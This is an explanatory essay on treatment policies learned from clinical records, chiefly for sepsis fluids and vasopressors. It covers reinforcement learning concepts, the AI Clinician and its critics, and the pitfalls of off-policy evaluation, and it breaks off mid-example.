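# Whether treatment policies learned from clinicians should be allowed to outperform them, and when to trust them

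## What a learned treatment policy is and what it means to outperform clinicians

A learned treatment policy is a rule for choosing medical treatment that a computer derives from patient records. The records show how clinicians treated earlier patients and what happened to them, and the resulting policy recommends treatment for new patients. Researchers have built such policies for problems including sepsis, mechanical ventilation, sedation, anaesthesia and insulin dosing. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that most of this work has used only historical data.

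A doctor in intensive care might be treating a 70 kg woman for septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure that follows an infection. She has already had just over two litres of fluid through a drip, but her pressure is still low, and the doctor is about to order more. A screen by the bed shows a recommendation for less fluid than the doctor plans to give and a higher dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, staged similar scenes in a simulation suite, with a mannequin for the patient, a researcher playing the nurse and a display of recommended hourly doses.

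Suppose the system recommends a departure, a treatment different from the one the doctor would have chosen. If the doctor follows the system only when it matches a plan already formed, every patient will be treated exactly as before. Following it against that plan may bring some benefit, but the doctor cannot use clinical judgement to confirm that the departure is a good one, because that judgement favoured a different treatment. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes the same dilemma, in which clinicians either take the time to reach their own opinion, so that the system adds little, or accept its advice blindly.

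The doctor may look again, notice signs of fluid in the lungs, and change the plan for reasons any colleague would recognise. The doctor has then checked the recommendation using ordinary judgement. It is harder when the doctor looks again and still wants to give fluid. A perfect copy of the doctor would never produce such a case, but Festor and colleagues point out that systems that aim to improve on standard care will recommend things the clinical team would not ordinarily have done.

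### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Much of the research on learned policies concerns sepsis, in which the body's disordered response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the blood vessels widen and respond poorly to the signals that normally tighten them, so blood pressure drops and the tissues receive too little blood. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, a study from July 2026, cites an estimate of 21.4 million sepsis deaths worldwide in 2021 and puts hospital mortality in septic shock above 40%.

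Doctors restore the pressure mainly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten blood vessels. Fluid refills the circulation, so more blood returns to the heart and the heart pumps more out. Only about half of patients respond to fluid, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, and too much can do harm, such as by collecting in the lungs. Norepinephrine is the usual first choice of vasopressor, but high doses can disturb the heart's rhythm or deprive tissues of blood. Vasopressin tightens vessels through a different pathway, and doctors often add it so that they can use less norepinephrine.

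How to balance these treatments is an open question. The current *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), published by the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), suggest at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, based on low-certainty evidence. For the patient above, that is the two litres she has already had. If her tissues are still short of blood after that, the guidelines suggest "either a liberal or a restrictive" approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital, again with low certainty. They suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine doses are escalating. The 2021 edition set the threshold for that step at 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, based on expert practice rather than randomised trials.

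Doctors fill the gap in different ways. When Festor and colleagues gave 38 intensive care physicians identical information about the same simulated patients, the doses they chose before seeing any recommendation varied widely. The doctor's choice and the recommendation on the screen in the opening case are therefore both within the range of defensible practice, and there is no known correct answer to compare them with. Sepsis attracts people who build learned policies because its treatment can plausibly be improved, but the lack of a correct answer also makes any claimed improvement hard to verify.

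### State, action, reward and policy

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with series of decisions whose consequences arrive later. *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (Brant, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) provides an example using records from 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania.

The *patient state* is what the system has on record about a patient at a given moment. Brant and colleagues arranged 38 features of each patient in four-hour steps and clustered them to define a set of states. The state always leaves out some information about the patient. Habli and colleagues note that hospital systems cannot record the fluid a patient loses through skin and breath, so a program might recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

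An *action* is a treatment choice. Here it was one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, with the lowest level of each being none. The *reward* is the number the system is trained to maximise, and Brant and colleagues set rewards and penalties to favour survival at 90 days. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action. It therefore specifies a dose, unlike the more familiar medical prediction models, which might put a patient's risk of death at 40% but leave the choice of treatment open.

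Two policies matter throughout. The clinicians' policy (the technical literature calls it the behaviour policy) is the pattern of choices already in the records. It belongs to no single doctor, and blends the habits of everyone who treated those patients. The learned policy is the rule that the system derives and then recommends. If *V*(π) stands for the average total reward that patients would collect under a policy π, then a learned policy is better than the clinicians' policy when

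*V*(π_learned) > *V*(π_clinicians).

The right-hand side is fairly easy to estimate, since the records show how those patients fared. The left-hand side is harder to estimate because it describes how patients would fare under treatment that nobody gave them.

A system can learn from the records in two ways. Behaviour cloning trains it to predict and copy the clinicians' choices without using outcomes. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the outcomes, searching for the policy with the highest expected reward over the whole series of decisions. Suppose the records contain 100 patients in roughly the same state. Eighty received more fluid, and 48 of them survived (60%). Twenty received more norepinephrine, and 14 survived (70%). A cloned policy that picks the most common choice recommends fluid, while a policy based on the unadjusted survival rates recommends norepinephrine.

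The second recommendation in the invented example is shaky because it rests on 20 patients, who may have differed from the other 80 in ways that were not recorded. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which imitating clinicians stays close to the evidence but only reproduces their practice, while maximising value draws the policy towards treatments that cannot be verified from the records.

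Reinforcement learning in its original form works by trial and error. This does no harm when a program is learning a board game, but a program learning to treat shock would have to give real patients bad doses to find out that they were bad. Reinforcement learning systems for healthcare therefore mostly learn offline, from fixed records. As Zhao puts it, "unsafe exploration is unacceptable". However, apps that send reminders or suggest exercise can randomise their messages at little risk. Type 1 diabetes also has a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for preclinical trials, and *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as an ideal place to train such a program.

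The restriction applies to testing as much as to learning. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) applies one learning method to simulated robots and to sepsis records. Researchers can run the finished robot policy in a simulator and watch how the robot moves. The sepsis policies are never used on live patients, so the paper has to rely on indirect measures to evaluate them.

### Four meanings of "outperform"

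Claims that a system outperforms clinicians can be based on very different measurements. Research on insulin dosing for type 2 diabetes includes examples of three.

One way to outperform clinicians is to agree more closely with senior experts than they do. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked a panel of experts to set insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, then measured how far their system's doses and other physicians' doses were from the panel's. The system was off by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate physicians and 0.95 for senior physicians. By this measure, the system outperformed the junior and intermediate physicians but not the senior ones.

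No result of this kind could show that the system outperforms the panel, because every departure from the panel's choice counts as an error, even one that would have helped the patient. Suppose the panel chooses 10 units for a patient who would have done better on 12. A system that recommends 12 scores an error of two units, while one that recommends 10 scores zero. A system might still match the panel more closely than any individual senior doctor does, which would be useful on a ward with no panel to consult. Training by imitation has the same limit, and Wang and colleagues observe that learning from expert labels assumes expert performance to be optimal. For sepsis, even the standard is doubtful, since Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that its treatment has no gold standard against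 which to calculate accuracy.

*Higher marks from expert graders.* Experts can instead judge treatment plans without knowing who or what produced them. The panel in the insulin study also did this, marking plans for effectiveness, safety and overall acceptability. Grading penalizes departures from clinicians' own choices less, because a grader may approve of a dose they would not have thought of. The marks still depend on what experts believe will happen to the patient. If intensive care doctors as a group thought extra fluid was safer than it is, they would mark down the recommendation in the opening case for the feature that made it better.

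A policy can outperform clinicians by achieving better intermediate measures, such as blood sugar or blood pressure, which are measured in the patient and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the dose. When Wang and colleagues tried their system on 16 patients, average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial had no control group, so it cannot separate the system's effect from that of being in hospital under close attention. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* by randomising 149 patients. Patients whose doctors received the system's advice spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6% for patients of senior endocrinologists working without it. The difference was small enough to be chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage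 points). The trial therefore showed that care with the system was not appreciably worse than care from senior specialists, but not whether it was better.

An intermediate measure is useful only to the extent that it tracks something patients care about. Zhao gives the example of length of stay, which a policy can shorten by sending people home too early. Blood pressure in septic shock has a similar weakness, because enough norepinephrine will usually raise it but may also harm the heart.

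*Better patient outcomes.* A claim to outperform clinicians is most convincing when it rests on survival, recovery and quality of life, because these are the purpose of treatment. Measuring them takes a long time and many patients, so much research uses one of the other measures instead. The choice of outcome is also not entirely neutral. *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026) argues that for some frail patients sepsis is the natural end of life. Systems trained on data that treat every such death as a failure will tend towards more aggressive treatment, and could prolong survival by days that the patient would not have wanted.

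Whatever the measure, the comparison must also specify which clinicians the learned policy is compared with. The clinicians' policy is an average over many doctors, who vary in skill and fatigue. A learned policy might do much better than that average and still do worse than the doctor treating a particular patient.

### Advising, acting unless stopped, and acting alone

How much the comparison matters depends on what the system is allowed to do. The American Medical Association (AMA) defines three levels in *CPT Appendix S*, part of its code set for medical services, which it revised in May 2026. At Level I, the software recommends a specific treatment and a physician must decide whether to carry it out. At Level II, the treatment goes ahead by default, but the physician has a reasonable opportunity to cancel it first. At Level III, the software starts treatment by itself and continues unless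 a physician intervenes. The physician reviews the software's performance over time. The AMA calls all three levels "autonomous" because even at Level I the software reaches its conclusion with no physician involved.

In the opening case, the software only displays recommendations. If the doctor is called away and does nothing, the recommendation lapses. If the same software controlled the infusion pumps and gave a ten-minute warning before adjusting them, the departure would take effect unless the doctor intervened. Patients would then receive different care under the same learned policy.

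The threshold for objecting also shifts when a system acts unless a doctor stops it. Festor and colleagues asked their physicians whether they agreed with each recommendation and, separately, whether they would stop it if it were about to reach the patient automatically. They separated the questions because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous. Under such a system, the patient may well receive that dose.

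The joint policy is what patients actually receive after clinicians have accepted, changed or rejected the recommendations. In the insulin trial of Ying and colleagues, physicians reviewed every recommended dose and adopted 752 of 760, so the joint policy was almost the same as the system's own. When doctors override (decline to follow) recommendations more often, the joint policy can be better or worse than the learned policy, depending on which recommendations they override.

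Zhao argues that the evidence a system needs should rise with how immediate and irreversible its actions are, which would put the heaviest burden on systems that act alone. Systems that only advise can still be regulated as medical devices. US law excludes some decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. One is that the software be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when treating an individual patient. A product that only displayed a dose on a screen would fail that condition if its makers intended doctors to follow it against their own judgement because of its record.

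## How a system can exceed the clinicians it learned from

Research points to three ways that a policy learned entirely from clinicians' decisions and their results could treat patients better than the clinicians do. It can apply their judgement more consistently. It can compare the results of different choices that clinicians made for similar patients, and recommend the better one. It can also join the early part of one patient's care to the later part of another's, which produces a course of treatment that no clinician followed from start to finish. Only the second and third require information about outcomes.

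### Removing inconsistency

A simple formula fitted to an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had each tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients in the same group of 861, using their scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses to set the weights.

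Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses. The average correlation (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. The gain was small, but 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% were still more accurate.

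A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same scores differently on different days, whereas a formula gives the same rating every time. The formula also loses something, because a weighted sum cannot express every valid insight. An equation separates the two effects:

*r*(psychologist) = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*r*(formula) = *G* · *R*ₑ

Here *r* is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the diagnoses. *R*ₑ is the correlation that the best possible weighted sum would achieve, and *G* measures how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with that sum. *R*ₛ measures how well the formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and *C* measures any accuracy in the part of the ratings that the formula misses. The average values in the study were *G* = 0.68, *R*ₑ = 0.46, *R*ₛ = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. The formula's correlation with the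 diagnoses is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the psychologist's ratings, this is multiplied by 0.77 to give 0.24, and the accuracy that the formula misses adds only about 0.05.

The formula's success may owe little to the weights it learned from the expert. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) took five data sets, including Goldberg's, and gave the variables random weights, fixing only whether each one counted for or against. On average these formulas did about as well as those fitted to the judges, and equal weights usually did better. One data set came from Dawes's own 1971 study of graduate admissions. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the students, although only 23 of the 111 students could be used for that figure. A formula fitted to the committee's behaviour reached 0.25, and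 equal weights reached 0.48. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which variables to look at but bad at combining them.

The effect is also weaker among experts than among novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks. Replacing judges with formulas raised the correlation by 0.07 on average, but by only 0.03 when the judges were experts. In medicine the average gain was zero. It rose to 0.35 on a smaller set of medical tasks after a correction for measurement error and similar problems, so the result for medicine depends heavily on that correction. Most of the medical tasks involved diagnosis or prediction. The task closest to a treatment policy had 40 general practitioners decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and the formulas did slightly worse than the doctors.

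Treatment records, unlike these studies, mix the choices of many clinicians, and pooling can itself remove errors. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the correlation rose to 0.35, and fitting a formula to the average did not raise it further.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model trained to imitate many experts can beat the best of them. A perfect imitator makes each choice as often as the experts do, including their mistakes, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. To do better, the model has to favour the most common choice in each situation, in effect taking a majority vote. In practice this means lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely options.

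Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, training models to predict the next move in games between human players below a certain rating. With the temperature close to zero, models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at around 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger players' moves varied less, so voting had fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. Most of the improvement came from a few positions, where the vote presumably avoided a serious blunder. They caution that this kind of gain is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

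A vote helps only if people make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and erred independently about the rest. A model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts gave the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. They point out that real people often share misconceptions, which a vote would preserve. They suggest learning instead from data in which people speak mostly about what they know best. Medical records may partly fit this description, since specialists see more of the patients they are trained to treat, although an intensive care doctor on a night shift has to treat whoever arrives.

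### Choosing by results

Clinicians may record useful information without making good use of it. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded features of the slides and rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients survived, but the coded features did predict survival once a statistical model had used the outcomes to weight them. A system that imitated the doctors' ratings, however consistently, would have been little use for predicting survival.

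The same difference arises with treatments. Imagine a condition with two possible treatments. Mortality is 20% with treatment A and 12% with treatment B, and the patients are otherwise alike. All the clinicians intend to give B, but because of haste or confusion they give A 30% of the time. Their patients' mortality is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 12% = 14.4%.

A system that copies the majority choice always recommends B, and mortality falls to 12% if clinicians follow it. Every clinician in this example slips equally often, so the system outperforms each of them even though it was trained without outcome data.

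Now suppose that there are no slips, but 60% of clinicians sincerely prefer A. Mortality is

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 12% = 16.8%.

Copying the majority now means giving everyone A, which raises mortality to 20%, or 32 more deaths per 1,000 patients than if each clinician had made their own choice. A cloned policy cannot tell whether clinicians chose a treatment by mistake or because they believed it was better. A system that also learns from outcomes can detect that patients on B died less often, and recommends B in both cases.

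In the second case, the learned policy beats the clinicians' average but only equals the 40% who were already giving B. It could beat every clinician if different clinicians were right about different patients. Suppose the mortality figures are reversed for half the patients, so that A is better for them. A doctor who always gives A and a doctor who always gives B will each have a mortality of 16%, while a policy that has learned which treatment suits which patients will have 12%.

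These results depend on assumptions that real records may not meet:

- The patients who received A must be comparable to those who received B. If clinicians reserved A for the sickest, it could have higher mortality even if it were the better treatment.
- The records must contain the reasons for treatment that also affect the outcome, so that the system can compare like with like. A doctor may have acted on a patient's appearance without writing it down, and such unrecorded severity can make a worse treatment look better.
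- There must be enough support, meaning that similar patients received each treatment often enough for the results to be reliable. With 30 patients on A and 20 on B, chance alone would make A look better about one time in five, despite its higher true mortality.

A system that learns from outcomes therefore relies on a fair comparison between treatments, rather than on the judgement of most clinicians. If the comparison is unfair, the system can recommend with high confidence a treatment that most clinicians were right to avoid.

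### Joining parts of different patients' care

When treatment takes several decisions, poor care later can waste a good opening, and the patient's death will then count against both. Offline reinforcement learning tries to separate them by giving every treatment in every state its own value. For the best possible policy, these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₛ′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) maxₐ′ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

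*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect from giving treatment *a* to a patient in state *s* and choosing the best treatments from then on. The immediate reward is *r*(*s*, *a*). *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the patient moves from *s* to the next state *s*′ after treatment *a*, and maxₐ′ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best treatment *a*′ in that state. The sum Σ averages this value over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

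The maximum allows the policy to depart from any single clinician. With it, the equation gives the value of treatment *a* followed by the best available treatment, even if the patients in the records who received *a* then received something else. Averaging over the treatments that clinicians actually gave next would instead give the value of *a* followed by ordinary care.

An invented example shows the effect. All patients arrive in the same state, and four hours later they are either stable or worse. Hospital X starts norepinephrine early, and 90% of its patients become stable. It then gives fluid freely, and 70% of the stable patients survive. Hospital Y starts norepinephrine late, so only 60% become stable, but it is then sparing with fluid and 90% of the stable patients survive. At both hospitals, half of the patients who get worse survive. Overall survival is

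X: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 68%

Y: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%.

Survival earns a reward of 1 and death 0, γ is set to 1, and the calculation works backwards from the final decision. For a stable patient, sparing fluid has a value of 0.9 and free fluid 0.7, so the maximum is 0.9. Early norepinephrine therefore has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The learned policy starts norepinephrine early, as X does, and then restricts fluid, as Y does. No patient in the records received that combination, but its expected survival is 86%, compared with 74% from copying the more successful hospital.

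Researchers call this stitching. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as combining parts of different sequences into ones that the data do not contain, and notes that earlier offline methods mostly did this implicitly, through the Bellman equation.

The join is valid only if "stable" means the same thing at both hospitals. Early norepinephrine may have stabilised some frail patients at X who would have got worse at Y. X's stable group would then be frailer on average, and Y's 90% survival rate might not apply to it. If the patient state does not capture that difference, the estimate of 86% is too high.

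Some methods create the joined sequences explicitly. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that pairs a patient who did badly with one who did well and looks for a moment when their recorded states were similar. It then attaches the later part of the successful treatment to the early part of the unsuccessful one and adds the result to the training data. Clinical records can be so sparse or varied that no suitable moment exists, in which case the method generates an artificial stretch of illness and treatment to link the two patients. The paper reports that the extra data improve learning, but the artificial stretch is a model's estimate of how a patient might get from one state to the other, and adds no new observation of a real patient.

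Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, asked when learning from outcomes is worth the trouble. Earlier experiments had given mixed answers, and several had found that cloning did better. They derived limits on how far each method can fall short of the best policy when every sequence has a bounded total reward. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limits are

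cloning: (*C*\* − 1)*H* + |*S*|*H*/*N*

offline reinforcement learning: √(*C*\*|*S*|*H*/*N*) + *C*\*|*S*|*H*/*N*.

*N* is the number of recorded steps, |*S*| is the number of states, and *H* reflects how far ahead the decisions matter. *C*\* measures how well the records cover the best policy. It equals 1 if the clinicians already follow that policy, and grows as the best choices become rarer in the records. More data shrink every term except the first one for cloning, because even an exact copy of the clinicians would repeat their mistakes. Offline reinforcement learning can keep improving, but only if the records contain the best choices. Otherwise, *C*\* is infinite and the limit provides no guarantee.

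Kumar and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning had the greatest advantage when the data contained many poor decisions, the sequences were long and the reward came only at the end. Their experiments used simulated robots, mazes and Atari games. Sepsis records are similar in that the decisions are inconsistent and the reward, survival, comes late. But unlike in those tasks, nobody knows the best policy, so nobody can calculate how well the records cover it.

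### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician was an early attempt to apply this approach to sepsis on a large scale. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), using 17,083 intensive care admissions from a teaching hospital in Boston. They used 80% of these to build the policy and the rest to choose between versions, then tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions from a separate database covering 128 intensive care units across the United States.

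For each patient, the researchers collected 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatments already given. They divided up to 72 hours of care around the onset of sepsis into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm assigned each step to one of 750 patient states, and the researchers added two end states for death and discharge. More states would have described patients more precisely but left too few examples of each.

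The actions formed a five-by-five grid of fluid and vasopressor doses, like the one Brant and colleagues later used. The highest ranges were more than 530 millilitres of fluid in four hours and more than 0.45 micrograms of norepinephrine (or the equivalent in another vasopressor) per kilogram per minute. The system received a reward of 100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and a penalty of 100 if the patient had died. There were no intermediate rewards, so it got no credit for raising blood pressure itself. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward three days away kept more than 80% of its value.

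To learn the policy, Komorowski and colleagues counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They started with a random policy and calculated its value. They then switched each state to the treatment with the highest value, and repeated both steps until the policy stopped changing. They did this for 500 different clusterings of the patients and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated performance.

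The policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor, as did the recommendation in the opening case. Patients in the test database received vasopressors 17% of the time, whereas the policy would have given them 30% of the time, mostly at low doses. When clinicians' vasopressor doses differed from the policy's, they were lower in 75% of cases. Trials have since compared fluid and vasopressor strategies directly, but a general shift towards less fluid and more vasopressor is a simpler proposal than a policy that sets doses for each patient.

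Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system had learned from many times more patients than a doctor sees in a lifetime, and that the value of its choices was "on average reliably higher" than the value of the clinicians' choices. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Other researchers dispute that estimate, which came from records of patients whose treatment was chosen by clinicians, not the system. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations, though these patients may have differed from the rest in how sick they were.

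The same group replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They described the work as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready as a medical device", and accepted that this first model could have learned some wrong decisions. They also conceded that their comparison of matching doses had a weakness, because it averaged the differences over each patient's stay. A patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little therefore counted as a perfect match.

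They defended the choice of 90-day survival by citing trials in which treatments improved short-term measurements such as blood pressure or urine output but did not improve survival, or even reduced it. A patient in septic shock can change a lot in four hours, and they acknowledged that the four-hour steps were coarse, explaining them as a compromise with the available data.

Critics objected that nearly two-thirds of the patients had never received a vasopressor and so did not need the system. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this objection treated doctors' decisions as the gold standard, when the point was to find out whether more patients should have received the drug. The reply is fair, but it also means that no one can defend the policy by citing its agreement with doctors.

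Their main argument for safety was that the AI Clinician chose only among treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians' recorded choices matched the recommendation. In the other 237, at most 5% did. The training records contained roughly 200,000 four-hour steps, or about 260 per state, so a treatment chosen 5% of the time in an average state would have about 13 examples.

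The group also checked its model by simulating patients under the clinicians' policy, which gave a mortality of 22.47%, compared with the actual 22.5%. This shows that the model could reproduce the results of ordinary care, for which it had the most data, but not whether it was right about the rarer treatments it recommended instead. To test those recommendations, both papers called for prospective clinical trials with the system running on real-time data.

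## Estimating a policy's results from records of other decisions

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the AI Clinician's value at 84.5, against 56.9 for clinicians, without treating any patients with it. Their method was off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Most learned policies have no other evidence to support them. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline reinforcement learning. Forty-five relied entirely on historical records, two used a simulator, and three tested a policy in a prospective trial with patients.

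### Reweighting the patients

Take the earlier example of 100 similar patients, in which 48 of the 80 given more fluid survived (60%), as did 14 of the 20 given more norepinephrine (70%). Suppose a new policy would give each treatment to half of such patients. Clinicians gave norepinephrine to only 20%, so each of those patients has to stand in for 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 patients. Each fluid patient stands in for 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Estimated survival under the new policy is

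(48 × 0.625 + 14 × 2.5) / 100 = 65%,

which is halfway between 60% and 70%, as it should be.

This is importance sampling. When treatment takes several decisions, the ratios for each step are multiplied together to give the patient's weight:

*w*ᵢ = ∏ₜ π_learned(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π_clinicians(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

*V̂*_IS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*R*ᵢ

Here π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that a policy gives treatment *a*ₜ to a patient in state *s*ₜ at step *t*, *R*ᵢ is the total reward of patient *i*, and *N* is the number of patients. Many learned policies recommend exactly one treatment in each state. The numerator is then 1 if the clinician gave that treatment and 0 otherwise, so a single mismatch removes the patient from the estimate.

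The estimate is right on average only if the records provide the same support and the same complete account of clinicians' reasons that learning from outcomes requires. The clinicians' probabilities must also be correct, but researchers usually have to estimate them from the same records. Small errors in these probabilities multiply across steps, so if each one is 10% too low, a patient's weight after ten steps is nearly three times too large.

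An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular sample. Suppose there are 1,000 patient records, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the policy throughout treatment, so each match gets a weight of 1,024. If two match and both patients survived with a reward of 100, the estimate is 2 × 1,024 × 100 / 1,000, or about 205, even though the maximum reward is 100. If none match, the estimate is zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in real sepsis records, with estimates outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude.

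Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

*V̂*_WIS = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*R*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

The result now stays within the range of rewards that real patients received. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as biased but consistent, meaning it can be wrong on average in a limited sample but approaches the right answer as records accumulate. In the example above, it gives 100, which is a possible value but is still based on two patients. Komorowski and colleagues used this version for the AI Clinician.

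### How few records match

If clinicians choose the recommended treatment half the time, independently at each of ten steps, the chance that they follow the policy at every step is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The AI Clinician's Boston database had 17,083 admissions, so about 17 would match at every step. The table gives the expected number of matches for other rates of agreement and lengths of treatment. The AI Clinician covered 72 hours, or eighteen four-hour steps.

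| Agreement at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,087 | 5,956 | 2,564 |
| 70% | 2,871 | 483 | 28 |
| 50% | 534 | 17 | fewer than 1 |

In real records, a stable patient who needs little treatment may match the policy at every step, so agreement at one step is not independent of agreement at the next. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from the same Boston database, using 750 patient states and 25 dose combinations, as the AI Clinician did. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always making the clinicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients. In principle, the weights correct for the excess of short stays, because a long stay that matched would count for far more than a short one, but they can't do so if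 no long stay matches.

Counting the matches can also be too generous, since a few patients may carry most of the weight. The effective sample size allows for this:

ESS = (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ²

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to 109² / 10,009, or about 1.2. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6.

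A common remedy is to soften the policy. Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a version of the AI Clinician that gave the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments the remaining 1%, so that no patient's weight fell to zero. Patients still count for very little if their clinicians departed from the recommendation. If clinicians chose the recommended treatment half the time and a particular alternative 10% of the time, receiving the recommended treatment multiplies a patient's weight by 0.99/0.5, or about 2, while receiving the alternative multiplies it by (0.01/24)/0.1, or about 0.004. A single departure of this kind reduces the patient's weight to about 1/475 of what it would have been with the recommended treatment.

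### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the AI Clinician's results in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* They pointed out that a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the clinicians in most runs of the evaluation. That policy would be indefensible in septic shock, so its high score cast doubt on the evaluation method.

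An invented example shows how this can happen. Half of all patients have mild sepsis, receive neither treatment and have a mortality of 5%. The other half have severe sepsis and always receive treatment. Their mortality is 30%, and would be 50% without it. Overall mortality under the clinicians is 17.5%. Only the mild patients' records match the no-drug policy, so its estimated mortality is 5%. This makes the policy look safer than the clinicians' decisions, although its true mortality would be 27.5%.

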